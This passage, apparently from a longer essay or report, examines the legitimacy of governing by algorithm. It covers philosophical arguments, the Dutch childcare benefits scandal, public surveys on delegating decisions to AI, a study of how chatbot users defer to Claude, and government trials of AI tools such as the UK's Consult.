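- **Enhancing people's minds with drugs or implants.** Modest improvements might narrow the gap between citizens and experts, but the systems could still exceed what any human can understand.
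- **Letting citizens monitor officials.** Recordings give people more data without telling them how an algorithm used it.
- **Pairing each person with an algorithm.** People would depend on whoever built their assistant, and might simply defer to it. Danaher notes that top chess players were often poor partners for a computer because they second-guessed it. Going further and merging minds with machines is speculative, and might leave no separate individuals whose participation needed protecting.

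He thought the best hope was to combine a legal requirement for reviewable systems with some form of enhancement, but he wasn't optimistic.

Personal AI assistants have become common since 2016, which makes one of these remedies more practical. A mother who receives a letter about her benefits can ask a chatbot which rule the office applied and how to appeal, though this only helps if the letter gives reasons. She may end up deferring to the chatbot, as Danaher feared, but she can check its answer against the rule.

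### Whether opacity is the real problem

*The root of algocratic illegitimacy* (Volkov, 2025) argues that Danaher oversimplifies, and that opacity makes government illegitimate only by leading to violations of the public's rights or of duties owed to the public. If a minister closes schools and refuses to say why, for example, parents can't tell whether she considered their children, and they can't contest her reasons. Volkov adds that algorithms do not seem to have such duties in the relevant sense, so standards developed for human rulers apply to them with less force, and anyone who thinks rule by algorithm is illegitimate would need a new argument.

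The claim about consequences is helpful because critics can use it to decide what to look for. The claim about duties matters less in practice because, even if a program owes nobody an explanation, the ministry that uses it still owes one. Similarly, the American officials who cancelled humanities grants on ChatGPT's advice remained responsible for the cancellations. Volkov's puzzle would become pressing only if no human institution were responsible for the algorithm.

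By contrast, *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) treats opacity as a defect in itself. It holds that legitimacy depends on whether people can recognise power as rightfully exercised, which they can't do if an authority is unable to connect its decision to the facts and the rules. If a secret program calculated every pension correctly, and anyone could have a person recalculate theirs, there would be little to object to on Volkov's account, but the secrecy would still be a fault on the 2026 paper's account.

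Chomanski (2022), in *Legitimacy and automated decisions*, accepts part of Danaher's argument. He imagines a city council that invites everyone to a public consultation but holds it somewhere only a helicopter can reach. He compares this to a government that says its algorithm is open to anyone who learns to read code. The poor are the least able to learn to read code and are often the most affected by the algorithm.

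But Chomanski thinks critics compare algorithms with officials who don't exist. He imagines a queen who judges criminal cases, and whose verdicts depend partly on whether she is hungry and whether her polo team has won. A sage who never explains herself begins to advise her, and independent auditors find that the queen's verdicts become more accurate. They later find that the sage would be more accurate still if she decided alone, so the queen defers to her whenever the two disagree. Chomanski argues that people who would welcome an equally accurate queen relying on skill she couldn't put into words should welcome this arrangement too.

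He also cites research suggesting that real judges don't reliably report their own reasons. In one study, judges said they weighed many factors when setting bail, but they mostly followed the prosecutor's recommendation. Most voters also know little about how government reaches its decisions. So people may lose less understanding to algorithms than Danaher supposes, and governments should mainly ask whether the algorithms improve results.

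This is a good reply to anyone who idealises human officials. However, a judge's stated reasons are useful even if they aren't what moved her, because a defendant can appeal against bad ones, and the sage gives the defendant nothing to appeal against. Chomanski's story also depends on auditors who know the right verdicts, and nobody knows the right verdict when the choice is between competing goals. The average voter's ignorance is also a poor guide to what individuals need. Hardly anyone studies how the benefits office works until it demands €10,000 from them, but then they have good reason to.

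### Susienka on decisions that nobody makes

All of these arguments leave open whether it matters who decides if the answer would be the same. Susienka, in *Bearing the Moral Weight* (2026), says that it does. Her argument concerns life-changing decisions by people with a duty to the person affected, such as a judge sentencing a defendant or a doctor treating a patient:

1. Someone in that position owes the other person recognition as a human being of equal worth.
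2. Recognition requires a moral agent who understands what the decision means for that person's life and takes responsibility for making it.
3. An AI can't do this, and an official who merely reports its output doesn't.
4. So handing over the decision wrongs the person, even if the AI reaches the conclusion a human expert would have reached.

Susienka describes this responsibility as bearing the moral weight. It differs from being accountable for mistakes, because something is missing when no one bears it, even if no mistake is made. She doesn't think letting a human override the AI is enough, since officials under pressure to conform will seldom do so and may end up mainly absorbing blame. She also thinks people who hand over such decisions diminish themselves. Borrowing from Dewey, she argues that citizens thrive partly by taking responsibility for their society.

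Susienka weakens her case by adding that we can learn nothing about an individual from probability, a claim that Grove and Meehl had already rebutted, but her main argument doesn't depend on it. A more serious problem is that human officials often fail to give recognition. A clerk with 60 files to finish by five o'clock may never think about the people in them. The argument is also harder to apply to a minister who closes every school in the country, because no minister could consider each pupil's life. Susienka accepts that someone who has suffered from biased judges might prefer an AI, and she wants the public to decide when people should have a right to a human decision.

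### Whether explanations would be enough

Suppose a benefits office's AI gave every claimant whose payment it cut a clear and truthful explanation. Existing language models can't do this reliably, and even if they could, it would satisfy only some of these authors.

An explanation would satisfy much of Danaher's demand for understanding, but he would also want the claimant to be able to argue back and change the result. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* requires explanation, and by its standard a truthful one that ordinary people could follow would remove most of the defect. An explanation would also remove Volkov's objection to opacity, to the extent that the claimant used it to defend her rights. Brennan would presumably value it as evidence that the system decides competently, while Chomanski could do without it if the system was accurate enough.

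Estlund would still ask what gave the system the authority to rule. An elected parliament could answer that it had passed the rules and authorised the office to apply them by machine, which is a better answer than saying the machine makes the best decisions. No explanation from an AI would satisfy Susienka, because there would still be nobody to bear the weight of the decision.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

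Working parents in the Netherlands can claim a childcare allowance, which the tax authority pays in advance and checks later. A parliamentary committee questioned ministers and officials under oath, and its report, the Dutch House of Representatives' *Unprecedented injustice* (2020), found that the authority had violated fundamental principles of the rule of law. The Associated Press reported that an innocent administrative error could be enough to start a fraud investigation. NL Times' *Parents faced 'unprecedented injustice' for years in childcare subsidy scandal* (2020) reported that from 2012 onwards the authority treated parents as fraudsters if they filled in a document incorrectly or paid too little of their own share of the costs, and stopped their allowances without giving reasons.

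The algorithm was a risk model that the authority began using in 2013. It learned from past claims, scored new ones for the risk that they were wrong, and sent those with the highest scores to officials to check manually. In July 2020 the Dutch Data Protection Authority found that the model had used whether an applicant was a Dutch citizen as an indicator, and ruled that this was unlawful and discriminatory. Amnesty International reported in 2021 that the officials who received a high-scoring file, like the parents, were not told why it had scored so highly.

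Officials also identified suspects without the model. In 2014 a fraud team became suspicious of a childminding agency in Eindhoven and stopped the allowances of more than 200 families who used it. The National Ombudsman criticised the treatment of the families in 2017. That year one of the tax authority's lawyers advised that the authority had acted wrongly and should compensate the parents, but her managers did not act on the advice.

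What ruined many families was the size of the debts. Take a mother whose childcare costs €12,000 a year, of which the allowance covers 90%. She receives €10,800 and has to pay €1,200 herself, but can prove that she paid only €800. In proportion, she would owe the authority €360. The authority instead read the law as "all or nothing" and demanded the whole €10,800, which is 30 times as much. (The figures are invented, but the rule was real.)

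The courts could have stopped this, but the Council of State, the country's highest administrative court, upheld the all-or-nothing rule until October 2019, when it decided that the law allowed the authority to reclaim less. DutchNews.nl's *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives* (2024) says that the court kept approving the approach even after its disastrous effects were known, and that it apologised in 2021. Members of parliament had passed the law and pressed for a crackdown on fraud. When they later asked questions, they repeatedly received late, incomplete and wrong information, according to DutchNews.nl's *‘Unparalleled wrong’ was done to parents accused of childcare fraud* (2020). The Dutch tax publisher Nextens summed up the committee's findings as a failure by the cabinet, parliament, two ministries, the courts and the tax authority.

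The cabinet resigned on 15 January 2021. Its formal response to the committee, Rijksoverheid's *Kamerbrief met reactie kabinet op rapport 'Ongekend onrecht'* (2021), came with rules for paying the parents a flat €30,000 each. Early estimates put the number of wronged parents at about 26,000. By 2025 the government had recognised more than 40,000 of the roughly 69,000 who had applied for compensation. These figures count parents, so they leave out most of the partners and children who lived with the debts.

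### How much of the failure was the algorithm's

The harm came from a combination of causes, so giving the model's share as a percentage would be misleading. The effect of changing one cause at a time is easier to describe. Without the model, officials would have chosen files in other ways, as they did in Eindhoven, and parents with missing receipts would still have owed everything. If officials had used the model but applied a proportional rule, a foreign mother might still have faced a discriminatory check, but her bill would have been €360. The model therefore helps to explain who came under suspicion, but it explains much less about why suspicion was so ruinous.

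Better predictions would not have solved the problem, because the mother in the example had failed to document €400 and a model that flagged her would have been accurate. Chomanski's advice to look at results is sound only if the results include what happens to people after they are accurately flagged. Asking Estlund's question would not reveal the fault either, because an elected parliament had given the tax authority its powers.

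Susienka's argument describes part of what the parents suffered, because officials treated them as suspects rather than as people in trouble. But humans made these decisions, and a sympathetic clerk who applied the all-or-nothing rule would still have bankrupted the family. The Regulatory Review's *The Political Limits of Algorithmic Governance* (2025) argues that a liberal state depends on officials who disagree with one another and resist, and that algorithms would not do this. The tax authority's lawyer did object, but it changed little because her managers could ignore her.

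Danaher's argument applies to the risk scores that nobody explained, but not to the all-or-nothing rule, which any lawyer could understand. Brennan's demand for competent decisions applies better to both, since treating a missing receipt as fraud is a careless way to decide whether to take away someone's income. But his remedy of a better-informed electorate would have done little to help, because it was highly educated ministers, officials and judges who failed.

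Volkov's account of opacity comes closest to identifying the wrong. The parents had rights to equal treatment, to reasons and to a fair hearing, and secrecy harmed them by making those rights hard to use. His account should add that the state also openly violated their right to a proportionate penalty. His doubt about whether algorithms have duties doesn't matter here, because the tax authority and the courts plainly had duties.

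Another Dutch case supports this reading. SyRI was a government system that combined personal data to find people who might be committing welfare fraud, using indicators that the government kept secret. In February 2020 a court in The Hague struck it down, objecting that without knowing how the system worked, nobody could check whether its intrusion on the right to private life was justified. Checking such systems is still difficult. *Governing AI Decision‐Making* (Mark and Morison, 2025) cites a 2024 audit which found that only 5% of the AI systems that Dutch public bodies reported were in the public register.

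## Who is willing to hand decisions to AI, from 2019

The Dutch parents never chose to have a computer score their claims. But if people who defer to experts also defer to machines, many are probably willing to let AI make decisions for them. Pollsters have asked about this since 2019, and more recently researchers have studied what people ask chatbots to do.

### European surveys since 2019

In January 2019 IE University, a private university in Spain, asked 2,576 adults in eight European countries how they felt about letting an artificial intelligence make important decisions about running their country. Its *European Tech Insights 2019* reports that 25% were somewhat or totally in favour. Support ranged from 19% in Portugal to 43% in the Netherlands, and graduates were at least as willing as non-graduates.

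The 25% may be slightly low, because the country figures average 29%. Unanswered questions could explain the difference. On another question in the same survey, 14% gave no answer. If as many skipped this one and the university still counted them in the total, 25% of everyone would be 29% of those who answered.

The question did not mention politicians. IE University mentioned them only when it described the result, in the report's summary and in its press release, *One in four Europeans favor Artificial Intelligence making policy decisions over politicians*. Someone who answered yes may have been thinking of a computer that sets interest rates, without wanting to replace the finance minister.

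IE University's *European Tech Insights 2021 (Part II)* (2021) reports that 51% of Europeans favoured reducing the number of members of their national parliament and giving those seats to an algorithm "that would have access to your data to maximise your interests". Protothema's *Most Europeans want MPs to be replaced by algorithms, survey shows* (2021) gives the sample as 2,769 people in 11 countries, including China and the United States.

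Support appears to have doubled in two years, but the change varied enormously between the six countries that took part in both surveys.

| Country | 2019: in favour of AI making important national decisions | 2021: in favour of fewer MPs, with an algorithm in their seats |
|---|---|---|
| Spain | 26% | 66% |
| Italy | 28% | 59% |
| France | 25% | 52% |
| Germany | 31% | 46% |
| Netherlands | 43% | 44% |
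| United Kingdom | 31% | 31% |

With roughly 250 to 320 people per country, chance could move a national figure by about six points either way, far too little to explain the rise in Spain or Italy. The new question is a better explanation, because it combined three proposals, and people could like one without liking the others. Having fewer politicians was popular in its own right. In September 2020, about 70% of Italian voters approved cutting their parliament from 945 elected members to 600, a proposal that had nothing to do with algorithms. The question also described an algorithm that would maximise the respondent's own interests. Few people would turn that down, although no real system could guarantee it.

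The university's press release, IE University's *1 in 2 Europeans want to replace national MPs with robots*, left out these details.

Another question in the 2021 survey suggests that many people who supported AI in parliament were judging their politicians. The university told respondents that AI's decisions were often more accurate than people's, and asked whether they would rather have a human or an AI decide about their own welfare payments. Only 30% of Europeans chose the AI, and 25% chose it for a mortgage. In Spain, 66% would have given an algorithm seats in parliament, but only 41% wanted one to decide their benefits. The two questions offered different kinds of answer, so the comparison is only rough. Still, people who saw AI as a better authority in general should also have wanted it to decide their own claims.

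By 2024 the question had changed again. Apolitical's *Report shows wide generational “AI divide”* reports that 34% of young Europeans would trust an AI app to vote on their behalf, while 67% of Europeans of all ages feared that AI would be used to manipulate elections. The university asked a different question each time, so its figures can't show whether Europeans have become more willing to hand decisions to AI.

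### The Collective Intelligence Project's surveys

The Collective Intelligence Project (CIP), which surveys people around the world about AI, reports in its *2025 Global Dialogues Index* that 58% of people trust AI chatbots more than their elected representatives. The index draws on seven rounds of questions to more than 6,000 people in 70 countries.

CIP has not always described this finding the same way. CIP's *A global snapshot of trust and AI*, which covers some of the same rounds, says in a heading that people trust chatbots more than their representatives, but says in the text underneath that people thought AI could make better decisions on their behalf. Those are different beliefs. A patient may think a program reads scans better than her doctor does and still trust the doctor more because the doctor cares what happens to her. If the 58% comes from the question about better decisions,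 it measures how competent people think AI is compared with politicians, and someone who despises politicians could rate AI higher without thinking it very competent.

In CIP's 2025 index, 55% of people trusted chatbots, but only about 34% trusted the companies that make them. Chatbots ranked above civil servants and faith leaders, and below family doctors and public research institutions.

In 2026, in the ninth round of its surveys, CIP asked 1,103 people in 69 countries a new set of questions. It reports that 36.6% agreed that AI could make better decisions on their behalf than elected representatives. If the earlier 58% came from the same question, agreement fell by 21 points, though a change in the answer options or the sample could also explain the gap.

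The same round included a question about how people would most like their community to handle decisions. Only 3.7% chose an AI that decides on their behalf, while 49.7% chose an AI that helps them understand the issues so they can decide for themselves.

One person can easily give all of these answers without contradiction. Suppose a woman thinks her councillors are lazy and that an AI would read the planning documents more carefully than they do. She agrees that AI could make better decisions, but she would still like to vote on the new bypass herself, with an AI to explain the traffic forecasts. Her answers differ because the first question was whether AI could make better decisions than politicians, while the second was who she wanted to decide, and she could choose herself. This combination of views was common. Even if everyone who wanted an AI to decide also thought it could do better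 than politicians, about nine in ten of the people who thought so did not want it to decide.

Only 8.4% of respondents to CIP's survey wanted another human to decide for them. This is some evidence against Sorota's account, in which citizens have settled into a habit of deference. But it is easier to say in a survey that you want to decide than to spend several evenings deciding about a bypass. Nearly half of the respondents also said that one of the main things stopping them from having a say was that their view would not change anything. People may therefore leave decisions to others without believing that others should make them.

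Support for delegation rose when CIP described it as applying existing rules. Given a choice between a longer meeting in person and an AI that quickly reaches an answer by applying existing rules, 33% preferred the AI. About nine times fewer people wanted an AI to decide on their behalf, although the AI would produce the answer in both cases. CIP counts this result as support for AI that empowers citizens. It could equally be a warning that people will accept a decision by machine if it is presented as a faster way of applying the rules, even though existing rules can be harmful, as the Dutch tax authority's all-or-nothing rule was.

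CIP's respondents were much more reluctant to let AI decide when more was at stake. Even assuming that AI decides more accurately than humans, 70.6% said it should never set a criminal sentence, and 65.8% said it should never decide the rules everyone lives under. Most of them thus share Estlund's view that being right is not enough to give someone authority over others.

In *Is it ok for politicians to use AI?*, the TrustTracker research team reports that people surveyed in Britain and Japan were open to members of parliament using AI as a tool, but deeply resistant to handing democratic decisions to machines. British politicians disagree about which uses of AI go beyond using it as a tool. The Conservative MP Tom Tugendhat has criticised colleagues for drafting speeches with ChatGPT, arguing that representatives should not outsource their judgement.

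CIP's percentages are a poor guide to what the world thinks. CIP called the participants in its 2025 index a representative sample of the globe, but said its 2026 round was not a nationally representative poll. It recruited people through Prolific, a website that pays them to take part in research, and 67% were under 35. In the 2021 European survey, people aged 25 to 34 were the most supportive of algorithms in parliament, while most people over 55 opposed them. CIP's figures therefore probably overstate the public's willingness to hand decisions to AI. The contrast between wanting AI's help and wanting to be replaced by it is more reliable than either figure, because the same kind of people answered both questions.

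### Trust in authority or distrust of people

There are two competing explanations for why some people are more willing than others to rely on AI. One is that people who respect authority extend that respect to machines, in which case people who trust human authorities more should also rely more on AI. The other is that people turn to machines because other people have let them down, in which case reliance on AI should rise as trust in human authorities falls.

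Viktoria Cologna, Niels Mede and colleagues (2025) surveyed 71,922 people in 68 countries and found average trust in scientists of 3.62 on a scale from 1 to 5, with every country above the midpoint. About half of the respondents wanted scientists to be more involved in making policy. Together with the high ranking of doctors and research institutions in CIP's index, this counts against the idea that people are turning to AI because they have given up on experts in general. If distrust is the cause, it is more likely to be distrust of politicians and officials. But the survey did not measure reliance on AI, so it can't show whether the people who trust scientists most also defer to chatbots most.

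Milella and Cabitza (2026), in *Perceiving AI as an Epistemic Authority or Algority*, tested the first explanation more directly. Between November 2022 and January 2024 they collected questionnaires from 610 people in Italy, starting with computer science students in Milan and spreading through their contacts. More than 60% were under 26. Some questions measured trust in automated systems, and others measured respect for authority, such as whether children need to learn it and whether the respondent, as a soldier, would obey an order he disagreed with. They then compared the answers with people's willingness to rely on AI in nine situations, including a criminal trial, a mortgage application and a disagreement between a satnav and a friend's directions.

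People who trusted automation were somewhat more willing to rely on AI in most of these situations. The strongest correlation was 0.26, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one, so trust in automation accounted for at most about 7% of the differences between people. Respect for authority correlated significantly with willingness to rely on AI in only one of the nine situations, the criminal trial, and that correlation was slightly negative (−0.11). Even this result may be due to chance, because if respect for authority made no difference and the nine tests were independent, there would still be about a 37% chance that at least one would look significant.

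The result counts against the simplest version of the first explanation, in which obedient people also obey machines. It is weaker evidence about deference to experts, because the questionnaire mostly measured attitudes to practical authority, such as an officer's, rather than theoretical authority. Someone who thinks children should question their teachers might still believe whatever an epidemiologist says.

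The main evidence for the second explanation comes from a much smaller study, *Trust in AI emerges from distrust in humans* (Galindez-Acosta and Giraldo-Huertas, 2025). In it, 55 psychology and nursing students at a Colombian university chose a guide for each of 30 everyday problems, such as how to find out when the light bulb was invented, or what to do about wanting revenge. The options were an adult, a peer, a priest, a voice assistant and an AI chatbot. The students chose the adult 35% of the time and the chatbot 28%. They favoured the chatbot for factual questions and people for social and moral ones.

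Students who had said beforehand that they had little trust in priests, peers and adults were more likely to pick the chatbot. Galindez-Acosta and Giraldo-Huertas call this "deferred trust", meaning that distrust of people shifts reliance to AI. However, the design of the experiment could have produced much of this pattern. A student who distrusted all three groups could choose only the chatbot or the voice assistant, because working it out alone was not an option. The researchers also fitted a separate statistical model for each guide in each situation, so some models were based on only a handful of choices. On average, the students trusted AI less than they trusted adults or their peers.

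Neither study could show what causes people to rely on AI, because both measured existing attitudes without trying to change them. Age alone could create a misleading link between distrust of officials and support for AI. Suppose that 60 of 100 young people distrust officials and 50 favour AI, while 30 of 100 older people distrust officials and 20 favour AI, and that distrust makes no difference to views on AI within either age group. Then 36 of the 90 people who distrust officials will favour AI (40%), compared with 34 of the 110 who trust them (31%). A pollster who ignored age would wrongly conclude that distrust makes people favour AI.

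Causation could also run the other way, since someone who gets patient answers from a chatbot every evening may grow less tolerant of her doctor. Still, if respect for authority were a major reason people defer to AI, Milella and Cabitza should have found a clear positive relationship among 610 people, unless another factor masked it. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to change people's trust in a human adviser, for instance by letting half of them see the adviser make a bad mistake, and then measure how closely everyone follows an AI's advice on a different question.

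Differences between countries don't settle the matter either. Spaniards, who have little confidence in their parliament, were keener on the 2021 proposal than the Dutch or the Swedes, who have more. That fits the second explanation. But 75% of Chinese respondents also favoured it, and surveys usually find very high trust in government in China, even after allowing for people who are afraid to admit distrust. Enthusiasm for technology, rather than either kind of trust, might explain the Chinese result.

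Current evidence suggests that dislike of politicians explains some of the support for replacing them with AI, and that trust in machines explains a little of people's willingness to rely on them. Nobody has shown that people who defer to human experts are especially likely to defer to AI. They may do so out of habit, without any opinion that a questionnaire would detect, so how they use AI is better evidence than their survey answers.

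### What people ask chatbots to do

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for signs that users were giving up their own judgement in 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, from one week in December 2025. To protect users' privacy, the researchers had Claude models read and classify the conversations. Two of the four researchers, Sharma and McCain, worked for Anthropic.

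Two of their measures are close to deference. The first, value judgement distortion potential, covers users who delegate moral judgements to the AI. In a mild case, the user occasionally asks for the AI's opinion about values but keeps the final say. In a moderate case, the user regularly treats the AI as the arbiter of right and wrong, for example by asking it whether she is a good person. In a severe case, the user systematically hands over moral judgement. The second, authority projection, covers users who treat the AI as an authority over them. It ranges from calling the AI the expert on some subject to declaring complete submission to its wisdom.

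Anthropic's summary of the study gives these approximate rates:

| | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delegating value judgements | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Treating the AI as an authority | 1 in 175 | 1 in 8,500 | 1 in 3,900 |

Severe cases of treating the AI as an authority were more common than moderate ones, which suggests that the severe cases were not simply stronger versions of the same habit. In many of them, users called the AI "Master" and asked its permission for everyday decisions, though some of this was role-play. The classifier also flagged conversations in which users had ordered the AI to call them master. Across the moderate and severe cases, users still most often treated the AI as an expert, mentor or adviser.

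Users who delegated value judgements mostly asked about their private lives, such as whether a partner was manipulative or whether they had behaved badly in a quarrel. Some asked for verdicts on public figures and institutions. Sharma and colleagues also studied distorted beliefs and delegated actions. When they combined moderate and severe cases of all three problems, the rate was highest for conversations about relationships and lifestyle, at about 8%. It was about 3% for legal and government matters, according to Anthropic's chart.

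Users nearly always asked for these verdicts and seldom argued with them. They also gave these conversations a thumbs-up more often than other conversations. In a separate sample of more than 500,000 user-rated conversations, the share with moderate or severe problems rose between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues could not tell whether people were changing how they used Claude or different people had begun to rate conversations.

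These rates are per conversation and are a poor guide to how many people are involved. If everyone had 20 conversations a week and severe delegation of values occurred at random in one conversation out of 2,100, about 39% of users would have at least one such conversation in a year. If instead a few users did it in every conversation, they would make up only about 0.05% of users. The true share is probably much closer to 0.05%, because a severe case by definition involves a systematic pattern, but the researchers could not track users across conversations.

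The classifications are also approximate. Claude's ratings fell within one level of a human's more than 95% of the time, but that is a lenient test on a four-level scale. The researchers were concerned about people ending up with false beliefs, or with judgements and actions that don't fit their own values, and did not treat deference as harmful in itself. In the main sample, they found no confirmed case of the AI distorting a user's value judgements, though users who had lost sight of their own values would be unlikely to mention it.

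*Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (Zu, 2026) found political content in 3.9% of 4.3 million chatbot conversations from 2023 to 2025, drawn from three public collections. Zu counted a conversation as political if at least one user message concerned real public power or the business of governing, from elections and wars to questions about how to claim a benefit or appeal against an official decision.

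Most of these messages were practical. Of nearly 249,000 political messages, 64.7% asked for information or an explanation, 13.0% for help with writing, and 11.8% for work on a document, such as summarizing or translating it. Only 9.4% expressed an opinion or made an argument. In the largest collection, questions about government services were about four times as common as questions about elections and voting.

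The people in these collections were not typical users. Some had agreed to let researchers keep their conversations in return for free access to a chatbot, and others had chosen to publish theirs. Political content appeared in 18.7% of the published conversations but in less than 4% of the rest. Zu used AI models to classify the messages, and human coders agreed with 77% of the political labels, so the true share of political conversations may be somewhat lower.

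The share was 4.0% in authoritarian countries and 3.1% in democratic ones. Zu suggests that people in authoritarian countries may be using AI in place of information that is scarce, censored or distrusted, which would fit the second explanation for reliance on AI. But people who manage to reach an American chatbot from such a country may also be unusually interested in politics.

People's use of chatbots largely matches what they told CIP they wanted. They mostly ask for help with understanding and paperwork, and seldom hand over their moral judgement outright. However, Zu classified only what users wrote, not the replies or what users did next, and had no separate category for asking a chatbot to make a political choice. A voter who asks which party's tax plan would leave her better off is asking for information. Her message would not show whether she then checked the answer against what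 she already knew about the parties or simply adopted it, as many people did in Shaw and Nave's experiments.

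## AI in ministries and parliaments, from 2023

Officials use AI much as other people do, mostly for paperwork and for help with long documents. Whether any policy judgement passes to the machine depends on which part of the work it does. For the minister who has to decide about schools, an AI could do five jobs, each of which hands over more than the one before:

1. Clerical work: it sorts letters from parents by subject.
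2. Summarising evidence: it reports what 10,000 parents wrote in reply to a consultation.
3. Framing options: it lists what she could do, such as closing only the secondary schools.
4. Recommending: it picks one of the options.
5. Deciding: the schools close because of its output, whether or not someone signs the order.

The line between summarising and recommending is blurred, because a summary of parents' objections that leaves out the most awkward one has already narrowed the choice. By December 2026, most of the uses that governments had confirmed were clerical work, summaries or lists of options, and fewer were recommendations. The clearest case of an AI's output becoming the decision was still the cancellation of American humanities grants based on ChatGPT's labels.

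### Emails and amendments

The British Treasury uses OpenAI software to summarise incoming emails and flag them under headings such as "high risk" or "meeting request". According to a briefing note quoted by The Independent, the software may suggest a standard line, but staff write and sign the reply. Officials put its accuracy at about 70% and said this was at least as good as the existing process. This use cedes little judgement to AI, though staff may take longer to read a warning filed under the wrong heading.

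*Governments Are Using AI To Draft Legislation. What Could Possibly Go Wrong?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) describes similar work in parliaments. The Italian Senate uses AI to group similar amendments, so that staff can spot duplicates and attempts to stall a bill. New Zealand's law-drafting office has tested using AI to write first drafts of the notes that explain each clause. In Estonia, a member of the public built an AI error-finder that flagged a fault in gambling legislation that was costing the state about €2 million a month in tax. The prime minister, Kristen Michal, then encouraged parliament to check bills with AI, a use that gives legislators more to judge.

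### Fifty thousand letters about water

The best-documented case is Consult, a tool that the British government's Incubator for AI built to analyse public consultations. Officials or contractors normally read a sample of the responses, list the themes, and then mark which themes each response mentions. Consult does the same with a language model, which is OpenAI's GPT-4o according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's official record of the tool. The model labels each response as for or against the proposal and extracts topics from batches of responses. It then merges similar topics, rewords them neutrally, and assigns each response to the topics that fit.

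In 2025 a commission reviewing water regulation in England and Wales used Consult on its call for evidence. According to *Ground-breaking use of AI saves taxpayers' money and delivers greater government efficiency*, a government press release, the tool sorted more than 50,000 responses in about two hours for £240. Experts then spent 22 hours checking the results. The release credits Consult with helping to speed up the government's decision to abolish Ofwat, the water regulator, but the commission recommended abolition and ministers agreed to it.

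Consult did less than the headline suggests. The Independent Water Commission (2025) reports that all but 1,769 of its 50,114 responses came through four campaigns. It considered the responses from two of these campaigns separately because they did not follow its questionnaire. Its policy experts themselves read the long submissions from water companies, regulators and environmental groups, which were the most likely to contain technical detail.

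Twenty-two hours is about 1.6 seconds per response, so the experts can't have read them all. In two other trials, reviewers took a median of 19 and 23 seconds to check a response. At that pace, the experts could have checked roughly 3,400 to 4,200 responses in 22 hours, or 7% to 8% of the total. That is enough to estimate an error rate, but nobody would have read the rest. The tool's official record acknowledges legal concerns about whether a department that uses AI has properly read and considered everything people sent.

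### How well Consult sorts

According to the press release, Consult agreed with at least one of two groups of human reviewers almost 83% of the time, while the groups agreed with each other 55% of the time. This comparison favours Consult because it could match either group. A reviewer who copied the first group's answers would agree with at least one group 100% of the time.

A note at the end of the release gives a fairer measure, the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and drops for both missed themes and wrong ones. If a person ticks themes A, B and C and Consult ticks only A and B, the score is 0.8. Consult scored 0.79 against one group and 0.82 against the other, and the two groups scored 0.74 against each other.

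Incubator for AI's *Consult Evaluation* (2025) describes a larger test, in which 125 reviewers checked 87,738 responses to a consultation about health and disability benefits. In the main phase, reviewers left Consult's themes unchanged for 73% of responses. In an earlier phase, pairs of reviewers who checked the same response chose identical themes 65% of the time. The Incubator concluded that Consult sorted at least as well as people do. It also found no difference in accuracy between responses from disabled people and those from others.

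But the reviewers saw Consult's answers before giving their own. Two people who separately correct the same draft will usually each end up closer to the draft than to each other, whoever wrote it. If each reviewer kept a random 73% of Consult's answers unchanged, both would keep the same answer only 53% of the time. Consult could therefore have scored higher in this test even if it was no better than a third person. Automation bias may also have led reviewers to accept some wrong themes because they were already ticked.

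As with VioGén, a better test would have people answer before they see the AI's output. The Department for Transport and the Alan Turing Institute used such a blind design in part of their evaluation of a similar tool.

### Who chooses the themes

Most of the judgement in this process goes into choosing the themes. Suppose 1,000 parents reply to a consultation on closing schools. 300 worry about exams, 250 about childcare, and another 200 about having no laptop at home, so exams top the list. If someone merges childcare and laptops into "pressure on families", that theme has 450 mentions and exams come second, so the minister gets a different message from the same replies.

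In *Consult Evaluation*, Makinson, Lowe and colleagues (2025) studied how officials made such choices in a Scottish consultation on non-surgical cosmetic procedures. Four policy staff reviewed the themes Consult proposed. They split one about "all protected characteristics" into a theme for each characteristic, because they knew what decisions the analysis had to inform. They found the work exhausting, partly because they could not change the themes after signing them off.

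Consult often failed to identify responses that the agreed list of themes didn't cover. It labelled responses "Other" 47 times, compared with 793 times for the reviewers. When the reviewers looked again, though, they often found that Consult's original, longer list had covered the response. They decided that they should have trusted the AI's themes more, and advised other departments to do so. The reviewers had checked every response before reaching that view, and a department that took their advice without doing the same would be deferring.

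Makinson and colleagues also compared how the themes ranked by Consult's count and by the reviewers' count, and concluded that the differences were negligible. Themes moved by only about one place on average, but in the question they used as an illustration, the top two swapped places. Consult's count was 318 mentions for one theme and 277 for the other, while the reviewers' was 250 and 329. On two other questions, one theme moved five places. A minister who asks only for the public's main concern could get a different answer depending on which count was used.

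Computer Weekly reports that the Department for Transport's team chose to spend scarce staff time on checking the themes, because people choose whether to respond to consultations and exact counts mean less as a result.

People also make choices before any software runs. The water commission gave respondents a list of outcomes and asked which mattered most to them. Among the 361 answers from people who chose "other" and explained why, the most common theme was nationalisation (19%), which ministers had already ruled out.

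Consult is still being trialled. Incubator for AI's *Processing consultation responses to support policymaking* states that the tool is taking no new consultations for now, with wider use planned for 2027. By then AI may also be writing many of the responses. Chris Schmitz, a researcher at the Hertie School in Berlin, told Stokel-Walker that a British service already uses AI to object to planning applications. If a ministry ranks concerns by how often they appear, anyone who can generate thousands of letters can move a concern up the list.

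### Asking a chatbot for ideas

In August 2025 the Swedish prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, told the newspaper *Dagens industri* that he quite often used ChatGPT and the French chatbot Le Chat for a second opinion. He asked them what others had done, and whether his government should think the complete opposite. Virginia Dignum, a professor of AI at Umeå University, objected that Swedes had not voted for ChatGPT. Kristersson's use sounds more like taking advice than deferring, since he also had human advisers and was looking for reasons to disagree with them.

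Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, asked ChatGPT why small businesses were slow to adopt AI and which podcasts he should appear on, according to records that *New Scientist* obtained in March 2025. The first question called only for an explanation, but explanations tend to suggest remedies. A minister who reads that small firms lack skills will think about training, and one who reads that they lack money will think about subsidies.

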